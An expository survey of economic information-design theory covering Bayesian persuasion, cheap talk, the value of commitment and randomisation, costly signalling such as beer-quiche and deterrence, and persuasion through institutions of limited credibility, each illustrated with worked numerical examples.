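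The shape of w also determines how much the sender should reveal. The sender should reveal nothing if w is concave and everything if w is convex, because with a convex w it is best to spread the posteriors as far apart as possible.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbying group that can pay for a public study of what policy would be best for society. The best policy is a number θ between 0 and 1. A benevolent politician wants to match it and loses the square of any error, so she chooses her expectation of θ. The group would like the policy to be αθ + (1 − α)θ*, where θ* is a fixed target above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the group's preferred policy depends on the facts. The group also loses the square of the distance from the policy it prefers. After some algebra, the only part of its payoff that the study can change on average is

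(2α − 1) × (the politician's expectation of θ)².

The square is convex, so the group should commission a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if α is below 1/2. Suppose θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Revealing it raises the average of the squared expectation from 0.25 to 0.5, so the group gains 0.15 if α is 0.8 and loses 0.15 if α is 0.2. The target θ* does not affect whether the group should commission the study, although an extreme target makes the group unhappier with every policy the politician might choose.

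In this model the lobbying group never funds a slanted study, although industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if slanted studies do benefit the group, then the audience is probably not fully rational, the group can distort results afterwards, or the real payoffs differ from those in the example.

A sender does not always reveal more when his preferences are closer to the receiver's. If the judge were willing to convict at a 0.4 probability of guilt, her preferences would be closer to the prosecutor's. He could then report "guilty" for 9/14 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, and she would convict 75 per cent of all defendants, on weaker evidence.

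### Certain or indifferent

In the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits and indifferent whenever she convicts. Both features are fairly general.

If the report that leads to acquittal sometimes covered guilty defendants, the prosecutor could add convictions without losing any by having the investigation expose some of them. In general, if one response is worse for the sender than every other response in every state, a receiver who chooses it under the sender's best strategy must be certain that it is the right response for her, though she may not know exactly which state has occurred.

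Now suppose the judge strictly preferred to convict after a "guilty" report. The prosecutor could report a few more innocent defendants as guilty, and the judge would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, when the sender gains from persuasion, the receiver is indifferent between two responses at any posterior that leaves every state possible. She is also indifferent at any posterior that leads to a response the sender cannot improve on. Their proof assumes that certain coincidental ties in the sender's payoffs do not occur.

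Because the judge is indifferent after a "guilty" report, even a little more evidence could change her verdict and would benefit her. A prosecutor who expects her to look for it should account for her search when calculating w. The graph of w then becomes smoother, and his best strategy may not leave her indifferent.

### Whether the receiver gains

On average, a receiver who understands the strategy cannot do worse by hearing the message, since she could ignore it and keep her default response. She gains only if some message leads her to a response that she strictly prefers to the default. No report does this for the judge, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the investigation. The judge would reach 70 correct verdicts out of 100 by acquitting everyone, and she also reaches 70 by following the reports, correctly convicting 30 defendants and correctly acquitting 40.

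Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same outcome when a firm decides what kind of trial to offer a consumer who would not otherwise buy. The firm's best trial makes some people certain that the product is not for them and leaves the rest just willing to pay for it, and the firm captures all the surplus. A car salesman, for example, might tell certain kinds of buyer to look elsewhere and use the credibility this earns to persuade the others.

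The receiver can do better when the sender needs to move her past more than one threshold. In the example with three responses, if the middle response is worth only 1 to the sender instead of 2, the sender's best posteriors at a prior of 0.2 are 0 and 2/3. The middle response is worth too little to the sender to justify stopping at 1/3. At 2/3 the receiver is indifferent between the middle and highest responses, but she gains from the message because she strictly prefers both to the lowest, which is her default. The politician gains even more from a lobbying group with α above 1/2, which tells her everything.

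Competition among senders can also shift the surplus to the receiver. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) models several senders who commit to strategies, after which the receiver picks one sender to deal with. If the senders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, the receiver gets all the surplus from the information in every equilibrium.

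Even a sender without rivals may choose a strategy when another outcome would be better for both sides. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, compare the sender's best strategy with every way of assigning responses to states, including ways that the receiver would not follow voluntarily. They cite earlier work by Ichihashi showing that, when there are only two responses, no alternative to the sender's choice helps one side without hurting the other. They then study a buyer who can buy nothing or choose among several products, each right for her in a different state. With at least two products, the seller's best strategy is inefficient over a whole region of priors for almost all payoffs.

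The outcome is usually inefficient when the receiver's response is random in more than one state. In an efficient outcome, a single pair of weights on the two sides' payoffs must give every response that occurs in a state the highest weighted total for that state. If two responses occur in the same state, their weighted totals must be equal. One pair of weights can achieve this for a single state, as it does for the innocent defendants in the prosecutor example, but can do so for two states only by coincidence.

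### What commitment adds to cheap talk

Without commitment, the prosecutor would accuse every defendant, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit them all. Commitment therefore raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from zero to 60 per cent.

Some senders can persuade without commitment even though they want the same thing in every state. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) describes a think tank that advises a lawmaker. One of two reforms is good, the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 0 if he keeps the status quo. The lawmaker is willing to pass a reform only if he believes it is good with probability at least 3/4.

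The think tank cannot simply tell the truth, because the lawmaker would then pass whichever reform it named, and it would always name reform 2. But it can make its recommendation of reform 2 less persuasive. Suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. After a recommendation of reform 2, the lawmaker believes that reform 2 is good with probability exactly 3/4. This leaves him indifferent about passing it, and he does so only half the time. A recommendation of reform 1 proves that reform 1 is good, so he always follows it. Both messages give the think tank an expected payoff of 1, so it has no reason to misuse either.

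With commitment, the think tank's best strategy is the same, but the lawmaker no longer has to turn down half of the recommendations for reform 2. He can always follow them, and the think tank's payoff rises to (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 1) = 5/3. Without commitment, his refusals deter the think tank from recommending reform 2 more often than that strategy allows. Arieli and colleagues point out that the argument for using only recommendations fails in cheap talk because the receiver may have to randomise after some messages, as the lawmaker does here.

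Lipnowski and Ravid show this comparison on a graph for any sender whose payoff depends only on the response. Without commitment, all the messages a sender uses must earn the same payoff, so it can join points on the graph of w only with flat lines. The best it can achieve is the *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest curve on or above the graph that never dips and then rises again. A committed sender can also use sloping lines, so it can reach the concave envelope. The gap between the two envelopes is the value of commitment. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) examines an intermediate case, in which the sender can depart from its strategy only in ways that leave the overall frequency of each message unchanged.

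Lipnowski and Ravid show that, with finitely many states and responses, for almost every prior such a sender either gets its best feasible payoff from cheap talk or would strictly gain from commitment. The think tank gains from commitment unless reform 2 is good with probability at least 3/4 (or certain to be bad). More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't do better in any communication game than it could with commitment. This is because the receiver's equilibrium posteriors average to the prior whatever the game's rules, and a committed sender could produce the same posteriors.

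### Commitment and randomising

The prosecutor's best investigation randomly treats some innocent defendants differently from others. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, show that a sender gains from commitment if and only if a committed sender does strictly better by randomising than by assigning a single message to each state.

The result requires finitely many states and responses. It is generic, meaning that it holds for all preferences except a set of measure zero. It compares the committed sender's payoff with the sender's payoff in their best cheap-talk equilibrium, which may not be the equilibrium the parties play.

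Suppose a committed sender has a best strategy that never randomises. Generically, after each message, the receiver then strictly prefers her response to any alternative. The sender could therefore switch messages in any state with some small probability without changing her responses. If the sender preferred the response to a different message in some state, this switch would raise its payoff, and the original strategy would not have been the best. So the sender has no reason to depart from the strategy after learning the state, and cheap talk works as well as commitment.

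For the other direction, suppose cheap talk earns the full commitment payoff. Kamenica and Lin show that, generically, the receiver cannot randomise in such an equilibrium, because the sender could then improve its payoff by splitting her posterior into two. The sender also generically cannot randomise between messages that lead to different responses, because it would have to be indifferent between those responses in some state. Any messages it mixes in a given state therefore lead to the same response, so it can merge them without loss.

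Despite this link, commitment can help even without randomising. A prosecutor who could commit but not randomise would choose the fully revealing investigation and win 30 per cent of cases instead of none. Kamenica and Lin also construct cases in which commitment is worth a great deal and randomising almost nothing, and cases in which the reverse is true.

They also prove that if a sender in cheap talk needs to randomise to get its best equilibrium payoff, it would gain from commitment. The converse is false. The prosecutor gains a lot from commitment, but he has no use for randomising in cheap talk because he never gets a conviction there anyway.

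Computer scientists have shown that finding the sender's best cheap-talk payoff, even approximately, is computationally intractable in general. With commitment, the problem becomes a linear programme that a computer can solve quickly. An analyst can therefore solve the linear programme and check whether any optimal strategy avoids randomising. If one does, the sender generically gains nothing from commitment.

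Kamenica and Lin apply their result to schools. They call a grading scheme fair if it gives the same grade to students who are alike in everything that matters to employers or to the school's interest in placing them. A school can grade unfairly without randomizing, by letting grades depend on irrelevant traits. If a school strictly prefers to bind itself to some grading policy, such as a fixed curve or a cap on the average grade, its ideal scheme is unfair. A school with a curve may still grade fairly, because a curve gives it less control than full commitment would. The argument also treats the school and its teachers as one sender, but a school might impose a cap only to stop teachers from avoiding complaints by giving high grades.

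To find out how often commitment matters, Kamenica and Lin treat every combination of payoffs between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the receiver has n responses, commitment has no value for at least 1/nⁿ of these combinations, and the share approaches 1/nⁿ as the number of states grows. This limit is 1/4 with two responses and 1/27 with three. When there are many states, commitment is almost always valuable unless the sender can already get its favourite response in every state. That requires the receiver to be willing to follow each request knowing only that it is what the sender wants. With many states, the chance of this is about 1/n for each of the n responses, so the chance that it holds for all of them is about 1/nⁿ.

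A sender who doesn't need commitment may still tell the receiver nothing useful. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7, the judge would convict every defendant, including the innocent ones, without an investigation, so the prosecutor would gain nothing from commitment.

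## Commitment to actions that affect payoffs

The prosecutor cares about his report only because it affects the verdict. Many senders also gain or lose directly from the action the receiver sees. A company that settles a complaint or a government that mobilises troops reveals something to outsiders about what it knows, but it also has to pay for the settlement or mobilisation. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr work out what such a sender can gain by committing to a strategy when its action is the receiver's only source of information.

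### A payoff graph for each action

The main example is an organisation that handles internal grievances. It investigates each claim, learns whether the claim is valid, and then either dismisses it or provides a costly remedy. Donors, advertisers and campaign groups, who count as a single receiver in the model, see only the decision, because confidentiality rules stop the organisation from discussing the case. If they think the organisation has probably mishandled the claim, they retaliate, for example by withholding donations or organising a boycott.

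Suppose the organisation gets 1 from dismissing a claim and 0 from remedying it, and loses 0.5 if the stakeholders retaliate. The prior probability that a claim is invalid is 0.45, and the stakeholders' posterior probability is q. They tolerate a dismissal if q is at least 0.6. They tolerate a remedy only if q is low enough, since they also object to payouts on invalid claims.

The organisation's payoff now depends on its action as well as on the stakeholders' belief, so each action needs its own graph. The graph for dismissal has a height of 0.5 when q is below 0.6 and a height of 1 from there on. The graph for a remedy has a height of 0 when q is low and −0.5 when it is high. In general, the graph for action a is

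w_a(q) = Σ q(θ) v(a, r_a(q), θ),

where r_a(q) is the receiver's best response to action a at the posterior q. When the sender uses only costless messages, every message has the same graph, which is why the prosecutor's problem needed only one.

The lowest point on the dismissal graph is higher than the highest point on the remedy graph. Without commitment, the organisation therefore dismisses every claim, no matter how the stakeholders would interpret a remedy. The stakeholders learn nothing from the dismissals, so q stays at 0.45 and they always retaliate. The organisation gets a payoff of 0.5.

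Now suppose the organisation adopts a binding procedure that remedies 5/11 of valid claims and dismisses all other claims. Out of 100 claims, 55 are valid and 45 are invalid. The organisation remedies 25 valid claims and dismisses the other 75, of which 45 are invalid. After a dismissal, the stakeholders' posterior probability that the claim was invalid is 45/75 = 0.6, just high enough for them to tolerate the dismissal. The organisation's average payoff rises to 0.75.

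The sender gains even though it would rather dismiss any given claim and face retaliation than remedy it. Each remedy lowers its payoff by 0.5 compared with a dismissal that provokes retaliation. But for each claim it remedies, the stakeholders tolerate three dismissals they would otherwise have punished, and each of these raises its payoff by 0.5.

### The join envelope

On a diagram, this procedure is a straight line from the remedy graph at q = 0 to the dismissal graph at q = 0.6, and its height at the prior is 0.75. The concave envelope's height at the prior is 0.875, because it joins two points on the dismissal graph, one at q = 0 with a height of 0.5 and the other at q = 0.6 with a height of 1.

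The organisation can't reach 0.875 through its actions alone. It would have to dismiss every claim and yet leave the stakeholders certain that some of the dismissed claims were valid and 60 per cent sure that the others were invalid. But the stakeholders would see the same action each time, and Bayes' rule gives only one posterior for each action, which in this case is 0.45.

For two graphs, the *join* is the set of all line segments that connect a point on one to a point on the other. With more actions, it contains every weighted average that uses at most one point from each graph. The *join envelope* is its upper edge. At the prior p, its height is the maximum of

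Σ τ(a) w_a(q_a), subject to Σ τ(a) q_a = p,

where τ(a) is the overall probability of action a and q_a is the single posterior that follows it. The sender can achieve any combination that meets this condition, because the formula for recovering a strategy from its posteriors works for actions as well as for messages. Here it gives the probability of remedying a valid claim as (1 × 0.25) / 0.55 = 5/11.

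This restriction also limits how many posterior beliefs the sender can produce. An organisation with two actions can produce at most two, however many responses the stakeholders have.

The best procedure depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability that a claim is invalid | Best payoff from committing to actions | Share of valid claims remedied | Best payoff if free messages are also possible |
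|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | None | 0.667 |
| 0.35 | 0.583 | 64% | 0.792 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 45% | 0.875 |
| 0.55 | 0.917 | 19% | 0.958 |
| 0.7 | 1 | None | 1 |

If at least 60 per cent of claims are invalid, the stakeholders tolerate dismissals even without remedies. As the proportion of valid claims rises above 40 per cent, the organisation has to remedy a growing share of them to keep the posterior probability that a dismissed claim is invalid at 0.6. When 70 per cent of claims are valid, it has to remedy 50 out of every 100 claims for the stakeholders to tolerate the dismissal of the other 50, and it only breaks even. If more than 70 per cent are valid, it stops providing remedies and accepts the retaliation.

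The join envelope in this example is flat at 0.5 up to a prior of 0.3 and then rises to 1 at a prior of 0.6, so it is not concave, unlike the envelope in Bayesian persuasion. A sender who can commit only to actions may therefore gain on average from evidence that other people might reveal before the sender acts, whereas a sender who can already commit to any costless messages never does.

### Confidentiality and free messages

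Suppose the confidentiality rules are lifted, and the organisation can commit to both what it discloses about each claim and how it resolves the claim. Its best plan is to dismiss every claim. For 25 of every 100 claims, it discloses that the claim is valid, dismisses it anyway and accepts the retaliation. The stakeholders tolerate the other 75 dismissals because 45 of those claims are invalid. The organisation's average payoff is (25 × 0.5 + 75 × 1) / 100 = 0.875.

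The organisation gains 0.125 from being allowed to speak, and people with valid grievances lose all 25 remedies. Whether or not it can speak, it also dismisses 30 other valid claims without retaliation. Under confidentiality, the organisation has to remedy some claims to persuade the stakeholders that its dismissals are reasonable. When it can speak, it can persuade them with messages alone. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr suggest that this gives confidentiality rules a purpose beyond protecting privacy.

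The argument works only under fairly narrow conditions. The organisation must be able to bind itself to a procedure that the stakeholders can see. Otherwise it dismisses every claim, regardless of the confidentiality rules. The proportion of invalid claims must be between 30 and 60 per cent. Retaliation must also reduce the organisation's payoff by less than a remedy does. If retaliation reduced it by 1.5 instead of 0.5, the organisation would rather remedy a claim that everyone knew to be valid than dismiss it. It would then choose the same procedure with or without free messages, and confidentiality would make no difference.

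Confidentiality would also have to hold against people outside the organisation. If a newspaper exposed the same 25 valid claims before the organisation had ruled on them, the organisation would dismiss them along with the rest and get 0.875.

*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) uses the example of an online shopping platform to show that free messages can hurt receivers too. The platform sells a familiar product, B, and a new, more profitable one, A. It has data on whether A suits each consumer and decides which product each consumer sees first. The order affects sales directly because looking further takes effort. Consumers who understand the algorithm can also infer something from the order about whether A suits them.

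Suppose every consumer values B at 0.5. A suits a fifth of consumers, who value it at 1, and is worth nothing to the rest. A fifth of consumers, whether or not A suits them, always buy the first product they see. The others can look at the second product at a cost of 0.2. When they come across A, the reviews have a 20 per cent chance of revealing whether it suits them. The platform earns money only from sales of A.

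If the platform shows everyone A first, it sells A to only 23 per cent of consumers, because most of those who can search further buy B. If it commits to a transparent algorithm, it does best to show A first to everyone whom A suits and to 7/12 of the others. Consumers who see A first then believe it suits them with probability 0.3, which is just high enough to stop them from searching further, since B is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to them after the search cost. The platform now sells A to 59 per cent of consumers. Consumers also gain, because those who see B first know it is the better product for them and can buy it without searching.

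Suppose the platform also makes recommendations under a transparent rule. It recommends A to the consumers who would have seen it first, and B to the rest, but it shows A first to everyone. Consumers who always buy the first product now buy A even when the platform has recommended B, and other consumers have to pay the search cost to reach B. Sales of A rise to 66 per cent, and the average consumer's payoff falls from 0.39 to 0.30. Consumers do no better than if the platform always showed A first and told them nothing.

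Recommendations can help some consumers. When A is very unlikely to suit anyone, the platform's best algorithm without recommendations puts A first only for consumers it does not suit. Seeing B first is therefore good news about A and encourages consumers to search for A. Consumers who always buy the first product do badly under this algorithm. Boleslavsky and colleagues find that recommendations help these consumers because the platform can then give the good news about A without putting B first.

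### Committing to messages, actions or both

The organisation and the platform can each commit to actions alone or to actions and messages together. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr also consider a third case, in which the sender can commit to messages but not to actions.

With commitment to actions alone, the best payoff is the height of the join envelope at the prior.

Under *extended commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr's term for commitment to both messages and actions, the sender fixes the probability of every message-action pair in each state. The same action can lead to different posteriors when different messages accompany it, so the sender can average any points on any of the graphs. The best payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve on or above all the graphs. As in Bayesian persuasion, Bayes plausibility means that the sender cannot do better without changing the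 payoffs, the prior or the order of moves.

With commitment to messages alone, which the paper calls *pre-persuasion*, the sender commits to a public test before learning the state, and the receiver sees the result. The sender then learns the state and takes whatever action it likes, as in an ordinary signalling game. To find the best payoff, one keeps only the points on each graph where a pooling equilibrium exists, meaning that every type still possible would choose the same action. The best payoff is the height of the concave envelope of the remaining points.

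Pooling equilibria are enough because the test can provide all the information. Suppose that after some test result, different types tend to take different actions, and action a leads to the posterior q_a. The sender could instead design the test to produce q_a directly. Every type still possible at q_a was already willing to take action a, so all these types would take it and the payoff would be the same.

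If a sender can commit to actions, free messages add no value whenever some best plan under extended commitment uses at most one point from each graph. Such a plan exists if every action's graph is concave, because the sender can then merge two posteriors that follow the same action without loss. The dismissal graph is not concave because it jumps at 0.6, so the organisation gains from splitting its dismissals into two groups.

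Commitment to actions is essential if every plan that achieves the extended-commitment payoff requires some type to take an action it would abandon after learning the state. Once free messages are available, this commitment is not essential for the organisation, because its best plan is to dismiss everything, which it wants to do anyway. It can get the payoff of 0.875 by committing only to what it discloses.

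### Beer and quiche

Commitment to actions matters more in the beer–quiche game, which Cho and Kreps introduced in the paper that proposed the intuitive criterion. The sender is either tough or a wimp and orders beer or quiche for breakfast. A bully sees the order and decides whether to pick a fight. A tough sender gets 1 from beer and 0 from quiche, and a wimp gets the reverse. A tough sender loses nothing in a fight, but a wimp loses 2. The bully fights unless he believes the sender is tough with probability at least 0.4, and the prior probability that the sender is tough is 0.36.

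Out of 100 senders, 36 are tough and 64 are wimps. If all 100 looked alike, the bully would fight them all. He is willing to leave a group alone if at least 40% of it is tough, so a group with all 36 tough senders can include at most 54 wimps (36/90 = 0.4). The other ten wimps have to reveal themselves. The four versions of the game differ in how they do this and in what the senders have for breakfast.

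| What the sender can commit to | 36 tough senders | 54 hidden wimps | 10 exposed wimps | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beer: 1 | Beer, with a fight half the time: −1 | Quiche and a fight: −1 | −0.28 |
| Messages only | Beer: 1 | Beer: 0 | Quiche and a fight: −1 | 0.26 |
| Actions only | Quiche: 0 | Quiche: 1 | Beer and a fight: −2 | 0.34 |
| Both | Quiche: 0 | Quiche: 1 | Quiche and a fight: −1 | 0.44 |

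Without commitment, tough senders always order beer, because they get 1 from it even if they have to fight, so anyone who orders quiche is a wimp. If the bully never fought beer drinkers, every wimp would order beer, and if he always fought them, every wimp would order quiche. In equilibrium, 54 wimps order beer and the bully fights half of the beer drinkers, so a wimp expects −1 from either breakfast.

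A sender who can commit to messages does not need the bully to fight beer drinkers. A public test exposes ten of the wimps and leaves the bully's belief about everyone else at 0.4, so he leaves them alone when they all order beer. The wimps the test missed would prefer quiche, but the bully would assume that anyone who ordered it was a wimp and fight him. Each of these wimps now gets 0 instead of −1, which raises the average payoff by 0.54.

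A sender who can commit only to actions could get the same 0.26 by assigning beer to the group of 90 and quiche to the ten exposed wimps, but it can do better by swapping the two breakfasts. Quiche pleases the 54 wimps in the group of 90 and disappoints the other 36 senders. The ten exposed wimps then have to drink beer, which they like less, so that the bully can tell them apart from the 90. The swap makes 54 senders better off and 46 worse off, which raises the average payoff by 0.08.

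Under this plan, tough senders always order the breakfast they dislike, and only wimps drink beer. Beer therefore indicates a wimp, although it normally suggests toughness because tough senders want it more than wimps do. The committed strategy determines what beer indicates, so the sender can choose the meaning that makes breakfast most pleasant on average.

With these payoffs, inversion is best when the prior probability of a tough sender is between 1/3 and 0.4. Below 1/3, the sender has to expose so many wimps that the loss from giving them beer exceeds the gain from giving the hidden ones quiche. The best plan is then the conventional one, in which the hidden group drinks beer, and committing to actions gives the same payoff as committing to messages.

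Inversion is impossible without commitment to actions, because a tough sender who knew his type would prefer beer and a fight (worth 1 to him) to quiche in peace (worth 0). For the same reason, committing to messages alone cannot achieve 0.44. The best plan with both kinds of commitment gives everyone quiche and uses a message to reveal the ten wimps, but the tough senders would not follow it voluntarily.

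When the prior probability that the sender is tough is above 0.4, adding free messages to commitment to actions doesn't raise the sender's payoff. If half of all senders are tough, the best plan is for wimps always to order quiche and for tough senders to order beer a third of the time. The posterior is then 1 after beer and 0.4 after quiche, so the bully never fights, and the average payoff is 2/3. Free messages don't improve on this plan because the line joining its point on the beer graph to its point on the quiche graph is already part of the concave envelope. With commitment only to messages, everyone would order beer and the average payoff would be 0.5.

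Which kind of commitment is more valuable depends on the game. The organisation gets more from committing to messages than to actions (0.875 against 0.75), while the beer–quiche sender at a prior of 0.36 gets more from committing to actions (0.34 against 0.26).

### Costly signals that only need to be different

In Spence's labour market, education has to be burdensome enough to stop less productive workers from imitating more productive ones. A sender who commits to its actions does not have to deter imitation, and needs only two actions that the receiver can tell apart. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a country that wants to discourage an attack.

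The defender holds something that a challenger might try to take. A resolved defender would fight for it, and an unresolved one would give it up. Before the challenger decides whether to attack, the defender can "burn money" on military exercises or deployments, which in this model serve only as signals.

One of Sawada and colleagues' illustrations has payoffs that are easy to work through. The prize is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The defender would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs it 1.5 and the challenger 0.4. The challenger's own value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.5. A challenger who expects a fight has a 0.4 chance of winning, so it attacks only if the prize is worth more than 1 to it, which happens 60 per cent of the time. If the challenger knows that the defender is resolved, the defender therefore expects

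0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0.6 × 3 − 1.5) = 1.38,

before subtracting any money burned. If the challenger knows that the defender is unresolved, it always attacks and the defender gets 0.

Without commitment, an unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would keep the prize 40 per cent of the time, a benefit of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A resolved defender must therefore burn 0.32 to distinguish itself. With commitment, it can burn the smallest amount the challenger would notice, say 0.1.

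| Prior probability that the defender is resolved | Payoff without commitment | Resolved defender burns 0.1 | Unresolved defender burns 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.256 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 0.848 | 1.024 | 1.084 |

The challenger learns the state whichever type of defender burns money, so the defender should assign the cost to the rarer type. When the prior probability of resolve is above 1/2, that is the unresolved type, so a costly exercise signals weakness and doing nothing signals resolve. Sawada and colleagues call this a reversal of meaning. The beer–quiche game has a similar inversion, but it arises because tough senders and wimps prefer different breakfasts, whereas burning money costs both types of defender the same.

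The defender burns money only because each action can produce just one posterior. Its payoff is convex in the challenger's belief, so it wants to reveal its type completely. If it could commit to honest announcements, it would make them and burn nothing. Convexity is an assumption, but Sawada and colleagues show that it holds for several common distributions of the challenger's value when that value tends to be large compared with the cost of war. Commitment does not change how often war occurs. With or without it, war occurs only when a resolved defender meets a challenger who would attack even if certain of a fight.

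A defender might publicly stake its reputation on fighting instead of burning money, so that it would incur an "audience cost" if it backed down. With the same payoffs, an audience cost of 0.533 is enough to separate the types. An unresolved defender who made the threat would gain 0.32 on average from deterring attacks and lose 0.6 × 0.533 = 0.32 from backing down. A resolved defender fights if attacked, so it never incurs the audience cost and keeps the full 1.38, which is better than burning even 0.1. But if the defender can't create audience costs large enough to prevent bluffing, committing to a rule for burning small amounts of money gives it a higher payoff at every prior and leads to fewer wars.

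Reversal works only if the challenger knows the defender's rule. A challenger that interpreted military exercises in the usual way would mistake a resolved defender's inaction for weakness, attack, and end up in a war it would have preferred to avoid.

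## When the message may have been altered

The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion example has to report whatever his investigation finds. Suppose instead that he can sometimes rewrite the report before the judge reads it, and she cannot tell whether he has. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this situation in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. The sender announces a strategy π, which produces the message with probability χ, called the sender's *credibility*. Otherwise the sender learns the state and chooses the message freely. The receiver knows π and χ but sees only the message. When χ is 1 the model is Bayesian persuasion, and when χ is 0 it is cheap talk.

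Let σ(m | θ) be the probability that a sender who interferes chooses m in state θ. The receiver's posterior is then

q(θ | m) = [χπ(m | θ) + (1 − χ)σ(m | θ)] p(θ) / Σ [χπ(m | θ′) + (1 − χ)σ(m | θ′)] p(θ′),

where the sum runs over every state θ′. The receiver has seen π but, as in a game without commitment, has to guess σ from the sender's motives.

The judge can easily guess that the prosecutor would change any report to "guilty" if he could, since he wants a conviction whatever the facts. Suppose χ is 0.8 and he announces the same investigation as before, which reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. With his interference, 54 per cent of innocent defendants get a "guilty" report. The judge's posterior probability of guilt after that report is only 0.44, so she acquits everyone. The prosecutor can avoid this by announcing a more accurate investigation, which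 accuses only 2/7 of innocent defendants. The share of innocent defendants who get a "guilty" report is then 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 = 3/7, and the judge convicts 60 per cent of all defendants, as she did when he could not interfere. When χ is 4/7, the investigation has to be perfect to achieve this. Below 4/7 no investigation is accurate enough, and the conviction rate drops to zero. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tests this version of the model, with two states and two responses, in the laboratory.

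### The central bank

Lipnowski and colleagues' main example has a third response, which makes the effects of credibility less predictable. A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The firm can make a large investment of 2, a small investment of 1, or none. In a good economy, the large investment earns 1 and the small one earns 3/4. In a bad economy, the large investment loses 1 and the small one loses 1/4. If the firm believes the economy is good with probability q, it expects to earn 2q − 1 from the large investment and q − 1/4 from the small one. It therefore invests 2 if q is at least 3/4, 1 if q is between 1/4 and 3/4, and nothing if q is below 1/4. The prior is 1/2, so without further information the firm invests 1 and expects a profit of 1/4.

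The leader commissions a report from the central bank and chooses its data, methods and assumptions. With probability χ the bank publishes what those methods produce, and otherwise the leader dictates the conclusion.

If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best report has two possible conclusions, strong and moderate. The conclusion is strong three-quarters of the time in a good economy and one-quarter of the time in a bad one. The firm's posterior probability of a good economy is 3/4 after a strong report and 1/4 after a moderate one, so it invests 2 or 1 respectively. Each happens half the time, for an average investment of 3/2. The firm's expected profit is 1/2 after a strong report and 0 after a moderate one, which averages to 1/4, the same as it would expect without the report.

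Now suppose χ is 2/3 and the leader commissions the same report. If the firm invested 2 after a strong report, a leader who interferes would always publish one. Strong reports would then appear 5/6 of the time in a good economy and half the time in a bad one. The firm's posterior after a strong report would be only 5/8, so it would invest 1 instead.

The leader does better by commissioning a fully revealing report. In a bad economy, a strong report then appears only when the leader interferes, which happens a third of the time. After a strong report, the posterior probability that the economy is good is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4, just high enough for the firm to make the large investment. The firm sees a strong report two-thirds of the time and then invests 2. Otherwise it knows that the economy is bad and invests nothing. Average investment is 4/3, and the firm's expected profit is 2/3 × 1/2 =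 1/3.

The firm therefore earns more when the bank is less credible, because the leader has to commission a better report. It would earn even more, a profit of 1/2, if a fully credible bank issued a fully revealing report. But a leader with a fully credible bank would not commission that report, since average investment would be 1 instead of 3/2.

If credibility falls slightly below 2/3, the leader cannot compensate, because no report is more accurate than a fully revealing one. At χ = 0.65, a strong conclusion from a fully revealing report raises the firm's posterior only to 0.74. The firm would invest 1 after a strong conclusion and nothing after a weak one, so the leader does better by telling it nothing. Average investment falls to 1, and the firm's expected profit returns to 1/4.

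| Credibility | Commissioned report in a good economy | Commissioned report in a bad economy | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong 3/4, moderate 1/4 | Strong 1/4, moderate 3/4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | Strong 2/3, moderate 1/3 | Always moderate | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | Strong 6/7, moderate 1/7 | Moderate 3/7, weak 4/7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2/3 | Always strong | Always weak | 1.333 | 0.333 |
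| 0.65 | Uninformative | Uninformative | 1 | 0.25 |

When χ is between 3/4 and 1, the leader can offset the interference completely by commissioning a more accurate report, so the firm reaches the same posteriors as often as it would without interference. When χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, the leader has to give up some moderate reports and admit more often that the economy is bad. In this range, average investment is 2χ and the firm's expected profit is 1 − χ.

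### The best payoff without credibility

To solve the model for any χ, Lipnowski and colleagues assume that the sender cares only about the response. They combine the concave envelope of the sender's payoff graph w, which is used when the sender has full credibility, with Lipnowski and Ravid's quasiconcave envelope, which is used for cheap talk.

Lipnowski and Ravid derive that envelope from a simpler test. A strategy *secures* a payoff s if each of its messages would earn the sender at least s from a receiver who believed it. For any s at least as high as the payoff from revealing nothing, some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender s if and only if some strategy secures s.

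The strategy that secures s need not be an equilibrium. In the earlier example with two reforms, telling the truth secures the think tank's payoff of 1, even though its equilibrium recommendations are noisier. In general, the sender makes each tempting message less informative until the receiver is indifferent and can respond so that the sender earns exactly s. The sender cannot improve an unfavourable message this way, so its worst message limits what it can get.

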